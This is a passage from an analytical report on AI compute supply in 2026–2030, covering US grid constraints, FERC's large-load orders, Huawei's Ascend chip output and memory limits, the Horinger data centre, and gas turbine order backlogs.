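Gas is plentiful nationally. The United States produces more than 100 billion cubic feet a day, and a gigawatt of small turbines burns roughly 0.2 billion. Finding a site near a pipeline with spare capacity is harder. Patel believes the gas line was one of the reasons xAI chose its Memphis site. If gas prices rise by a dollar per million British thermal units, an hour on an H100 costs about 1.5 cents more.

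Labour is more worrying. About 5,000 people worked on the 1.2 GW Abilene site at its peak. At that ratio, building 20 GW at once would employ about 83,000 people, and building 100 GW would employ more than 400,000. The United States has about 800,000 electricians. Patel calls labour a "humongous constraint" and expects electricians' wages to double or triple. But Patel expects developers to need fewer people on site, because factories in Asia will assemble power and cooling equipment into large blocks and ship them ready to connect.

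On-site generators can also cause problems for the grid. On 22 July 2026, after a routine disturbance on the transmission system, data centres in PJM's region switched nearly 3.9 GW of demand to their own generators without warning. PJM (2026) reported that this was the largest such switch in its history and that it affected voltage and frequency well beyond the region. PJM has since proposed rules that would make large computing sites stay connected through brief disturbances.

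### Data centres beside existing power plants

A developer can also use *co-location*, which means building next to a power plant that already has a grid connection and plugging in on the plant's side of it. Data centres in PJM's region preferred this because ordinary connections took so long, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. The arrangement started an argument about who should pay for the grid, because a co-located data centre may draw almost nothing from the grid on a normal day but still depend on it when the plant breaks down.

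In December 2025, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity, found PJM's existing rules for data centres and other large loads located at power plants unjust and unreasonable. It told PJM to offer new kinds of service with charges that more closely match what a data centre takes from the grid. Johnson writes in *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* that the order also makes it harder for large loads to avoid transmission costs.

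A 500 MW data centre beside a 400 MW plant could use *firm contract demand* to reserve 100 MW from the grid and pay for that amount. If the plant failed, the data centre would have to cut its use to 100 MW or start its own generators. With *non-firm* service, PJM can withdraw the power when the grid is strained. An interim service would let a customer use whatever power the grid could spare until PJM's upgrades were ready.

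PJM had to write detailed terms before anyone could connect under the order. The law firm McGuireWoods reported that FERC accepted some of them in June 2026 and sent others back. FERC gave PJM 60 days to submit the next version, according to Traders Union's *FERC revises PJM transmission order*, so developers were unlikely to have final rules before the autumn.

### FERC's June 2026 orders

On 18 June 2026 FERC told six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large loads or propose better ones. A large load here means a new customer that needs at least 50 MW and connects to a high-voltage line. The six regions serve nearly two-thirds of the country's electricity load (Wilson and Li, 2026, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*). The orders don't cover most of Texas, whose grid is largely outside FERC's authority, or utilities elsewhere that don't belong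 to one of the six regions.

FERC left the details to each operator but set out what it wanted to see:

- Operators should study applications in 60 to 90 days and ask for larger financial commitments as a project advances, to discourage speculative requests.
- Customers should commit to paying a minimum amount towards grid upgrades, even if they never build or use less power than they planned.
- Every region should have rules for co-location. FERC was already dealing with PJM's in the separate case.
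- Customers willing to reduce their demand should have their own types of service, including temporary service during upgrades.
- Operators should consider studying a data centre and a new power plant near it together. If the plant generates no more than the data centre uses, flows on the rest of the grid barely change, so fewer lines need upgrading.

The operators had until 17 August to respond, but they asked for more time to rewrite their rules instead of defending them. On 14 August, FERC (2026) gave PJM a 90-day pause, which moved its deadline to 16 November, and the others got similar extensions. All six filed proposals between 13 and 19 November, according to Gayed's (2026) investor newsletter, *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*.

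The dates below are the earliest on which a new applicant could get a decision. They assume FERC takes the 60 days it normally has to act on a filing of this kind. For every operator except PJM, they also include 60 days for the study, which is the time FERC wants it to take, though some operators may take longer.

| Operator | Main area | Earliest decision for a new applicant | Price at which the operator cuts non-firm loads |
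|---|---|---|---|
| SPP | Central plains | Possibly 2026, under rules FERC had already approved | $25 per MWh |
| MISO | Midwest and part of the South | March 2027 | $100 per MWh |
| NYISO | New York | March 2027 | $200 per MWh |
| CAISO | Most of California | March 2027 | No set price |
| ISO New England | New England | About August 2027 | $250 per MWh |
| PJM | Mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest | March 2028 | No set price |

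SPP was well ahead of the others because FERC had already approved SPP's rules for studying and serving large loads, according to Wilson and Li. Those rules also let a power plant start supplying a nearby data centre before completing the standard interconnection process. New England's date is later because its new process would not open until 1 June 2027, according to Headwaters Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026).

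PJM matters most because it has the biggest cluster of data centres. PJM (2026) plans to study generators and large loads together and finish in one year instead of two. It asked FERC to decide within 120 days, by mid-March 2027. An applicant that entered a one-year study immediately after that would have its answer in March 2028.

Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, argues on behalf of corporate electricity buyers that the plan would slow connections for both power plants and customers. These buyers would benefit from a faster process, so their objection deserves some weight. Combined studies could also bring back a problem of the old queue, because PJM may have to restudy the generators in a group if one large data centre drops out.

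A data centre might connect soon after approval where the local grid has room, but one that needs a new line or large transformer could wait for years. Wilson and Li expect the orders to have little immediate effect, although they think the queues will eventually shorten. Outside SPP, the orders had almost no effect on power supply in 2026.

Some grid operators also made changes that could help power plants. Howland (2026) reported in November, in *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*, that FERC had approved faster studies for about 125 GW of generation and storage in MISO's queue. MISO had also planned to file a special agreement by the end of July for on-site plants that send no power to the grid, according to the law firm Day Pitney. These plants shouldn't need the long studies that MISO carries out for plants that export electricity.

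### Using capacity built for peak hours

Much of the grid's capacity is unused outside the hours of highest demand. US power plants generated an average of about 506 GW in 2025, but demand in the lower 48 states reached about 759 GW one afternoon that July. A data centre that stops drawing power from the grid during the few peak hours can use the spare capacity the rest of the time without adding to peak demand.

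Patel suggests that enough batteries and rarely used gas plants could free 20% of the grid, or about 200 GW. That looks optimistic because the total of about a terawatt includes solar and wind farms that may be producing little when the power is needed. Operators also shut plants for maintenance in mild months, so some of the capacity that looks idle in April isn't available.

Still, the economics are attractive. A 1 GW computing site that shut down for 0.25% of the year, the share in Ostrovsky's estimate, would lose $25–33 million of its $10–13 billion in annual rent. The owner could instead keep the chips running with a battery. Covering 1.25 GW for four hours takes 5 GWh, which would cost $1.25 billion at $250 per kilowatt-hour. That is far more than the lost rent, so the battery makes sense mainly if the grid operator requires it or the cuts are frequent. It would also pay for itself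 if it brought the connection forward by five to seven weeks.

The new rules could require far more than 22 hours of cuts a year. SPP's trigger of $25 per megawatt-hour is an ordinary wholesale price, so a non-firm customer there might lose grid power often. The customer would much rather pay that price than lose power, because an H100 that rents for $2.40 an hour and uses 1.7 kWh in that time earns about $1,400 for each megawatt-hour it consumes. A data centre on these terms would need generators that can run for long periods, so it would still have to build most of an on-site plant.

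PJM would have no price trigger, but customers on its flexible services would have to cut their use within five minutes of an instruction. According to Gayed, PJM would suspend the service for 120 days after one failure and end it after a second. A company with billions of dollars of chips on site would probably want backup power even if it expected very few cuts.

There is also a dispute over who makes the rules. States have traditionally regulated retail customers, including data centres, while FERC regulates the transmission system. PJM earlier proposed to connect data centres that brought no new power supply, provided they agreed to lose power first in a shortage. FERC rejected most of that plan on 9 October (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). FERC said the cuts would intrude on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory. PJM's November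 proposal relies instead on services that customers choose, which may be easier to defend.

Cutting demand at peak hours also does nothing for a site that is still waiting for its transformer or substation.

### Local opposition and state moratoria

Some opponents of data centres want to stop construction altogether. In early 2026, lawmakers in several states, including New York and Georgia, introduced bills to pause new data centres. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

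A ban on new projects would have had little effect on capacity in 2026, since the sites opening that year were already under construction. It could matter more by 2028. Local opposition can have a faster effect if a county refuses to rezone land or a court overturns a permit. Developers usually respond by building somewhere else, and Patel thinks they will find willing communities in places such as rural Texas, Wyoming and New Mexico. Moving delays the project, though, especially if the company has already applied for a grid connection.

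### Whether power or chips limited growth in 2026

Patel thought in the spring that US power would not be a serious obstacle and that chips would be the harder problem. Patel made this claim most strongly about 2030, expecting the supply of ASML's lithography machines to be the main limit that year. For 2026, Patel described shortages of both chips and finished data centres.

Patel reported data centre delays affecting Oracle, CoreWeave, Nebius, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and said some providers were delivering less capacity than they had promised. Patel didn't say how much of this was due to power and how much to construction or equipment. But PJM said in November that neither generation nor transmission was keeping up with demand. Companies would also have had little reason to pay extra for on-site plants if they could have got grid power quickly.

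There is good evidence of a chip shortage too. Nvidia had reserved much of TSMC's capacity early, which left Google short, and Patel expected a severe memory shortage. Customers were also committing to H100s for another two or three years at higher rents than before. Newer chips do much more work per watt, so if only electricity were scarce, owners would want to unplug their H100s and use the power for newer ones. The commitments suggest that customers couldn't get enough new chips, although existing contracts and the cost of refitting old buildings also keep H100s in use.

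Power supply was also growing quickly. If each chip draws 1,000 watts, plus power for the rest of the server and networking equipment, Patel's 20 GW could run about 11.5 million accelerators. Even if a quarter of the capacity went to ordinary computing, the rest could run 8.6 million, nearly twice as many as Nvidia sold worldwide in 2025. This comparison is rough because newer chips draw more power and other companies also make accelerators, but using all 20 GW would have required a large increase in chip production as well as in power.

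Some of the expected demand for power may not have been real. PJM had planned an emergency purchase of 6,800 MW of new supply to cover a future shortfall. By November it might have needed as little as 630 MW because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large customers, according to analysts cited in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). The lower figure weakens the case for a long regional shortage, but a company with a finished building and no substation still can't draw the grid power it needs.

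A company could also run short of computing capacity because it had ordered too little. Patel says Anthropic signed fewer computing contracts than OpenAI because it feared bankruptcy if its revenue fell short. When its revenue grew much faster than expected, it had to look for capacity at the last minute, at higher prices and from suppliers it would once have avoided. More power plants would have helped Anthropic only if someone had already bought the chips and built the data centers.

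The United States was probably close to its limits on both power and chips in 2026. Companies with chips on order and unfinished sites were short of power, or at least of powered buildings, while others couldn't get enough new accelerators. Counts of chips in storage and of empty, powered data halls would show which group was larger, but companies rarely publish either. On the available evidence, power limited total US computing capacity less than it had in late 2025, because developers had found ways to buy power and chip buyers had fewer alternatives.

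## 2026 in China: what Huawei can build as foreign memory runs out

Chinese companies had electricity to spare in 2026 but struggled to get accelerators, partly because of their own government. After President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China, Washington required Chinese buyers to use the chips inside the country, while Beijing told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations, Tom's Hardware reported. Few sales could meet both conditions, and Nvidia told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data centre market. The Council on Foreign Relations had estimated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

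Without those imports, new supply had to come mainly from Chinese designers, of which Huawei is the largest. Huawei's output depended on whether it could find enough memory, because its stockpile of foreign memory from 2024 was running out.

### Where 1.5 million accelerators come from

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend units in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It based that total on how many chips each source of memory could support. The last two columns below are calculated from the chips' specifications.

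| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100e | Share of total memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 | 31% |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled in 2024 | 430,000 | 327,000 | 36% |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 240,000 | 121,000 | 25% |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 | 8% |

Both versions of the 950 do 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about half the H100's rate. Epoch AI rates the older 910C at about 0.76 H100e. The rows add up to 867,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's total of 880,000.

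Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei therefore makes a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the computing power, so its total is less than 4% of Nvidia's.

Only a third of Huawei's units use foreign memory, but those units provide 42% of its computing power and 44% of its memory bandwidth. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM and no substitute for it, it would make 240,000 accelerators, and Nvidia's output would be nearly 200 times Huawei's.

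### The weakest inputs

The 910C figure depends on how much of the 2024 stockpile Huawei received. Epoch AI assumes 80%, which would have left Huawei with 2.8 million stacks at the end of 2025, enough for 280,000 chips after packaging losses. If Huawei's share was 70%, the company could make only about 150,000.

The other 150,000 910Cs depend on Epoch AI's speculative estimate of smuggling. Epoch AI thinks smuggled memory went into some of the chips Huawei made in 2025, which saved part of the stockpile for 2026. Without any smuggling in either year, Huawei would lose 230,000 units and about 18% of its computing output.

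The largest number in the table, 750,000 950PRs, comes from a press report of Huawei's shipping plans. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units, but that is also a company target. Revenue can be used as a rough check. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, which is $8,000 a unit if it ships 1.5 million. Epoch AI assumes a 950DT costs about $20,000, so 320,000 of them would bring in $6.4 billion and the other chips would average only about $4,700 each, which seems low. Huawei keeps some chips for its own data centres, which would partly explain the low average, but it may also have planned to make fewer than 1.5 million.

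The estimate for Chinese HBM is very sensitive to timing. CXMT was starting about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm, expected 30,000 a month by the end of 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches that rate only in December and that turning a wafer into a finished accelerator takes five months. Together these assumptions cut the estimated 2026 output from Chinese HBM by three-quarters. They seem reasonable, but a few months' delay at CXMT would push many of the 950DTs into 2027.

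The estimate for Nvidia is uncertain too. Its B200 and B300 chips are worth about 2.5 H100e each, so 5.9 million of them would come to less than 15 million H100e. The rest of the 23 million depends on how many of the stronger Rubin chips Nvidia ships late in the year. Even without any Rubins, Huawei's share would be only 6%, which is also the highest share within Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

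The H100e rating can overstate the 910C's performance. Epoch AI rates the other chips by their speed in FP8, an 8-bit number format, but the 910C doesn't natively support FP8, so Epoch AI compares the chip's 16-bit speed with the H100's. On work done in FP8, a 910C running at its 16-bit speed would be worth only 0.38 H100e, and Huawei's total would fall to about 700,000 H100e.

Software problems can further reduce useful output. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they never completed a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. But the delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim.

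### Why the Ascend 950 has smaller dies

Huawei designed the 950 for SMIC's factories, whereas many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC. A wafer holds about 80 of the 910C's 665 mm² dies or 140 of the 950's 400 mm² dies. At the defect density in Epoch AI's phone-chip example, 18% of the larger dies and 35% of the smaller ones would work. Each accelerator uses two dies, so one wafer would supply enough working dies for 7 of the older accelerators or 24 of the newer ones.

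The 950 is a modest chip as a result. It has 40% less logic silicon than the 910C, and its peak 8-bit speed is only about a third higher than the 910C's 16-bit speed. Huawei also used some of the smaller die for circuits that run programs the way Nvidia's chips do, which should make software written for Nvidia easier to adapt.

### Two versions for two kinds of work

Huawei split the 950 into two products because it was short of HBM. The 950PR, in mass production since early 2026, has 128 GB of memory that moves 1.6 terabytes a second. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of the year, has faster memory that moves 4 terabytes a second. Huawei lists the 950DT with 144 GB, but Epoch AI expects the first units to have 96 GB because CXMT probably can't yet mass-produce the taller memory stacks.

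Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses memory similar to LPDDR, the low-power type used in phones, which CXMT was already making in large volumes. A purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the processor to be HBM. Huawei hasn't confirmed this, and some Chinese coverage describes the 950's memory as Huawei's own HBM. If the 950PR does use HBM, China makes much more of it than Epoch AI believes.

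The two versions suit different stages of answering a user. In *prefill*, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. In *decode*, it generates the answer one token at a time, rereading the model's weights from memory for each token.

Suppose each weight takes one byte and needs two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. At full speed, the 950PR performs 625 operations for every byte it reads from memory, and the 950DT performs 250. A prompt of 2,000 tokens requires 4,000 operations per byte of weights, so both chips can run at their peak in prefill. In decode, a chip serving 100 users at once performs only 200 operations per byte. The 950DT then runs at 80% of its peak and the 950PR at 32%, although both have the same H100e rating. Real decoding is slower on both because the chip must also read stored data for each user's conversation.

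A data centre can do prefill on 950PRs and pass the results to 950DTs for decode. This makes good use of scarce HBM, but it works best if the operator has the right mix of the two chips. Models that write or reason at length need a lot of decoding, but Huawei is making more than twice as many 950PRs as 950DTs. The remaining 910Cs help, since each has twice the 950PR's bandwidth. Before the 950PR appeared, Patel and colleagues argued that slower memory was unsuitable for training leading models with modern methods or for running models at scale.

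Decode is also where Huawei competes best on price. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, a 950DT costs about half as much as Nvidia's B300 and has half the bandwidth, but the B300 delivers more than three times as much arithmetic per dollar.

### How many advanced wafers SMIC makes

Huawei also needs enough logic dies, and estimates of China's capacity to make them differ widely. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of the year, and called that conservative. In February 2026, Nikkei's sources put China's output of similar chips at fewer than 20,000 wafers, according to *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) by TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm. TrendForce doesn't give the period, but the figure is presumably monthly.

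The two figures cover different things. Nikkei's is for the whole country, including Hua Hong (another contract chipmaker) and several factories linked to Huawei, so it should be the higher of the two, but it is less than half the other.

One possible reason is that Nikkei's sources described output, while Patel and colleagues described capacity. A factory can have the tools for 45,000 wafers a month and finish far fewer while engineers are still adjusting the equipment. Each wafer also takes months to make, so output lags behind fast-growing capacity. SMIC had trouble importing equipment and spare parts, and its switch to Chinese tools made production less stable, according to TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025). SMIC may also have expanded more slowly than Patel and colleagues forecast.

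TrendForce's yield estimate raises a similar problem. It gives about 20% for SMIC's newer processes, N+3 and N+4, and says that most Chinese AI chip designers, including Huawei, use the more stable N+2. Epoch AI, however, believes SMIC makes the 950 on N+3. TrendForce doesn't say what die size its estimate assumes. If the 20% is for dies as large as the 950's, phone chips on the same process would yield nearly 60%. If it is for phone chips, less than 1% of the 950's dies would work, and Huawei could hardly mass-produce the 950 on N+3. If Epoch AI is right about the process, the 20% is much more likely to be for large dies.

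Huawei's 1.07 million 950s would need about 8,000 wafers a month at a 20% yield, or 4,500 at 35%, assuming 80% of finished packages work. The 910Cs may need few new wafers, because Huawei probably had dies left over from 2025, when memory was already the tighter limit. So even Nikkei's lower figure would be enough for Huawei's 2026 accelerators.

It would leave much less room for growth, though. At a 20% yield, 8,000 wafers would be at least 40% of China's advanced output on Nikkei's count, and phone chips and other companies' accelerators need wafers too. Cambricon, Huawei's best-known domestic rival, wanted to ship 500,000 accelerators in 2026, but TrendForce doubted it could get enough capacity at SMIC. If China used every advanced wafer for 950s, it could make about 2.7 million a year with 20,000 wafers a month and a 20% yield, or more than 10 million with 45,000 wafers a month and a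 35% yield. Memory was the limit in 2026 either way, but on the lower figures logic could become the next limit fairly soon.

### Huawei's September announcements

At its annual conference in Shanghai on 17 September 2026, Huawei moved up the launch dates of its next chips. The 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, and the 960PR in the third quarter, one quarter early, according to *华为全联接大会* (董, 2026), a report for a Chinese financial news site. Huawei says both will double the performance of their predecessors, which would make the 960DT roughly as fast as an H100 at arithmetic.

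Launching the 960DT earlier doesn't give Huawei more memory. According to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), the 960DT will have 288 GB, as much as three 96 GB 950DTs. Three 950DTs together provide about 1.5 H100e of computing power, while one 960DT would provide about 1. If memory stayed equally scarce, switching production to the 960DT would therefore cut the total computing power Huawei could produce with its HBM by a third. Buyers might still prefer the 960DT, because a large model would need fewer chips and less communication between them.

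Huawei also presented a smaller system than it had promised. It sells many of its accelerators in *supernodes*, groups of chips joined by fast links to work as one machine. In 2025 Huawei announced a supernode with 15,488 of its 960 chips. The one it showed in September has 4,096, or 74% fewer, according to 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市 專家潑冷水* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Experts cited in the report blamed shortages of production capacity and HBM. The 950 supernode looks similar. Huawei planned 8,192 chips, but the working machine it exhibited in July had 1,024.

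Huawei may not have dropped the larger design. Udinmwen (2026), in *Huawei’s newer systems can support models containing 10 trillion parameters*, calls the system with just over 4,000 chips the 960E, which suggests it may be one of several versions. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, still describes clusters of 15,488 chips. Even if Huawei did drop the larger design, the reason could be engineering, since a larger supernode has more parts that can fail. The size of a supernode is also weak evidence of how many chips Huawei makes, since the company can use the same supply to build a few large machines or many small ones.

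Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, was more direct about supply. He admitted that production couldn't meet demand even within China and that the company couldn't expand abroad in the near future. A supplier has some reason to exaggerate demand, but not to turn away foreign customers it could serve.

Huawei also said it had shipped more than 1,000 supernodes to over 370 customers, but did not say how many chips each contained. 董 describes them as 950 systems, while TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) says they are 910C systems. TechNode's version fits the production estimates much better. Huawei had sold more than 900,000 910Cs by the end of March, and a thousand of its standard 910C supernodes would use 384,000 of them. A thousand 950 supernodes of the size shown in July would use over a million chips, almost all the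 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

The announcements did little to change Huawei's position in 2026. A week later, Somala and Bye (2026) still estimated in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei would produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia.

### What Huawei built at Horinger

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows what the company can do with a lot of land and power but a limited supply of chips. Cottier and Bye (2026) studied it for Epoch AI in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They used satellite images to count the cooling units on and around the buildings, then estimated how much heat the units could remove and how much computing equipment that would support. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined IT capacity of 286 MW. Blurred fan blades and water vapour above the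 cooling towers suggested which buildings were running.

Three of the four buildings were in use by August 2026. Reportedly, only about 76% of the racks in the district are occupied, so Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that 170 MW of IT power is in use. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling four months earlier. That gives about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, which together equal about 81,000 H100e.

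Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The satellite images can't show which chips are inside, and the 90% range for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, or about 3% to 13% of Colossus 2. Horinger's capacity is close to that of the world's largest site two years earlier, a Google data centre that Epoch AI lists at 80,000 H100e in August 2024.

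Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. One of them, which ByteDance may use, has 123,000 H100e and 221 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*.

To match Colossus 2, Horinger would need nearly 1.5 million 910Cs. They would draw about 3 GW including cooling, which is a lot for one site but not for China. Chip supply is the bigger problem, because Huawei had sold only 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, and Horinger had already used about 11% of them.

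The empty racks are weaker evidence of a chip shortage, since data centres often have some unused space and the 76% covers other companies' buildings too. Horinger's buildings also took about two years on average to go from the start of shell construction to full operation, so there would not have been finished buildings there for all the extra chips in 2026.

### Spare electricity and inefficient chips

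Yew and Wen (2026) argue in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that China's electricity boom could help it narrow the AI gap with the United States. The extra power helps mainly by making Huawei's inefficient chips affordable to run.

Huawei's standard 910C supernode does about 1.7 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack but uses roughly four times the power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. It uses 2.3 times as much power for the same arithmetic and 1.8 times as much for the same memory bandwidth. Some of the inefficiency comes from older manufacturing processes and from the optical links that connect 384 chips across 16 racks. Huawei says new optical parts in its 960 supernode save more than 550 kW, or about 130 watts per chip if the system has 4,096 chips.

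The picture is similar at Horinger, which gets about 480 H100e from each megawatt of IT power. Under Epoch AI's overhead assumptions for Nvidia servers, a megawatt would run 400 to 570 recent Nvidia chips, depending on the model, and provide 1,000 to 1,400 H100e.

The inefficiency doesn't cost much. A 910C at Horinger uses about 1.5 kW of IT power, or 2.1 kW with cooling and other losses. At an assumed 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $900 a year, while the chip itself probably costs thousands of dollars. Cheap power also lets Chinese companies keep older accelerators running.

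All 1.5 million Ascends from 2026 would need about 3.6 GW, based on the power per chip that Epoch AI assumes at Horinger. Running all year at full power, they would use about 32 TWh, or 0.3% of the electricity China generated in 2024. China could easily supply that, particularly if the data centres are in regions with plenty of power, even though its surplus is smaller than the construction figures suggest because most new generation goes to growing demand elsewhere.

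Even matching Nvidia's 23 million H100e with Ascends would take about 94 GW, or 8% of China's 2024 generation. China would struggle to build that much data centre capacity quickly. Al Jazeera's *China’s secret weapon in AI race with US?* cites the consultancy Rystad Energy's forecast that Chinese data centre capacity will nearly double to 60 GW by 2030. But matching Nvidia would also take 39 million Ascends, 26 times Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

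China is already planning data centres much larger than its chip supply can soon fill. The government's "Eastern Data, Western Compute" programme steers data centres towards western regions with cheaper electricity, and Inner Mongolia has signed about $27 billion of AI computing projects, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. DeepSeek's site there could draw about 1 GW and may partly open in late 2027 or early 2028.

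TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at the site to run its models. That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, yet they would use only about 400 MW. When DeepSeek can install them depends on how quickly Huawei can make them.

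## 2027 to 2030: how much power US data centres can expect

Most of the large power plants that will serve US data centres before 2030 are already on order or in a grid queue. A company that buys a heavy-duty gas turbine at the end of 2026 probably won't have it running until 2032, and a plant that joins a five-year grid queue at the same time will open at the end of 2031. Three things can still change: how many small generators developers buy, how flexibly data centres use the grid, and how many AI chips arrive to use the power.

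### Turbine orders and production plans

At the end of June 2026, GE Vernova, one of the three main makers of large gas turbines, had 116 GW under contract (GE Vernova, 2026). Firm orders accounted for 53 GW. The other 63 GW were *slot reservations*, claims on future production that customers have paid for but not yet turned into orders. The total had grown from 62 GW in September 2025 to 83 GW in December, according to GE Vernova's January earnings call.

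GE Vernova had been making about 3 GW of turbines a quarter and planned to reach 5 GW a quarter, or 20 GW a year, from the third quarter of 2026. It plans to make 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. It expects to have sold most of its output through 2030, and more than half of its 2031 output, by the end of 2026.

The autumn figures were higher again. The company had signed agreements for 52 GW since January and expected to have at least 130 GW under contract by December, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). It had signed 21 GW in the first quarter and 20 GW in the second, which leaves about 11 GW for the third. New agreements had therefore slowed but were still about twice what the company planned to ship.

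| Maker | Under contract in mid-2026 | Production |
|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 116 GW, including 63 GW of slot reservations | 20 GW a year from late 2026, 24 GW in 2028, 30 GW in 2030 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW of orders, not counting reservations | 15–16 GW in the year to September 2026, with more capacity planned |
| Mitsubishi | 32 or 35 GW of orders | Twice the 2024 level, at an unstated date |

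The figures for Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, including both Mitsubishi totals, come from Jaffe (2026), *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*. The wait for a Siemens turbine is about three years. In June, Siemens Energy expected its combined orders and reservations to reach 90–100 GW by the end of September, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). The company had no turbines left to sell before fiscal 2028, and its slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly.

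All three companies are expanding, but carefully. In the first half of 2026 GE Vernova gave shareholders about $4 billion and spent a combined $1.4 billion on research and capital investment. Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026) reported that Siemens Energy announced up to €9 billion of additional share buybacks in November. Mitsubishi's finance chief, Hiroshi Nishio, warned that doubling capacity did not mean the company would immediately try to double its orders.

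Moses Sutton, an analyst at BNP Paribas, thinks GE Vernova's 30 GW will depend on whether future orders firm up. His doubt is fair, but the expansion is cheap enough that the company has little reason to abandon it. Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) reports that GE Vernova is adding machines to its existing factories instead of building new factories. It had installed about 325 machines by the summer and expected to have 400 by the end of the year. The company can also use the extra capacity later to make spare parts, because its largest turbines need a major overhaul after about four years of constant running.

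Other suppliers may fill part of the gap. ServerNews reports that South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy in number of US gas turbine orders.

### Why a turbine order isn't data centre power

GE Vernova's 116 GW is for about 100 customers in 26 countries, and data centres account for only about 20%, or 23 GW. The rest is mostly for traditional customers such as utilities. Taiwan alone has more than 10 GW of the company's largest turbines running or on the way, and GE Vernova also reports strong demand from Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Mexico. Some of the turbines that American utilities buy will supply data centres through the grid, so 20% understates the industry's share of the power. But utilities also have to replace old plants and supply other customers.

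Siemens Energy expects the world to add 110–120 GW of gas turbines a year, of which 70–80 GW is a "base market" driven by factors such as the switch from coal to gas. That leaves 30–50 GW a year for data centres and other AI-related demand worldwide, which is a rough upper limit for US data centres. They may also take turbines from other buyers. Christian Bruch, the chief executive, said many other customers postponed their decisions after so much capacity went to US data centres.

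Slot reservations are less certain than orders. GE Vernova says customers have often paid 20–25% of the price, which suggests they are serious, but they may not have hired a construction company or arranged a fuel supply. GE Vernova doesn't count a reservation as an order until the project has a credible schedule.

A turbine also takes months to install after it ships. Scott Strazik, GE Vernova's chief executive, said that an aeroderivative turbine, the kind based on an aircraft engine, could be running six months after it shipped, while a heavy-duty turbine could take another 18 months on site. Heavy-duty turbines that ship in 2030 and 2031 will therefore start up in 2032 and 2033. Strazik said customers were buying aeroderivatives to supply power until then.

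The supply of stopgap power from aeroderivative gas turbines is fairly small. GE Vernova shipped 16 of these turbines in the second quarter of 2026. At about 50 MW each, they made up 0.8 GW of the 3 GW it shipped.

Given these delays, heavy-duty turbines that start running between 2027 and 2030 will have shipped between mid-2025 and mid-2029. GE Vernova should ship about 80 GW in that period, if its output in 2029 is halfway between the targets for 2028 and 2030. Data centres' 20% share would be 16 GW. Siemens Energy might ship 65 GW, and a similar share would add 13 GW. The total for data centres would be about 29 GW over four years, or a little over 7 GW a year, and some of it will go to data centres outside the United States.

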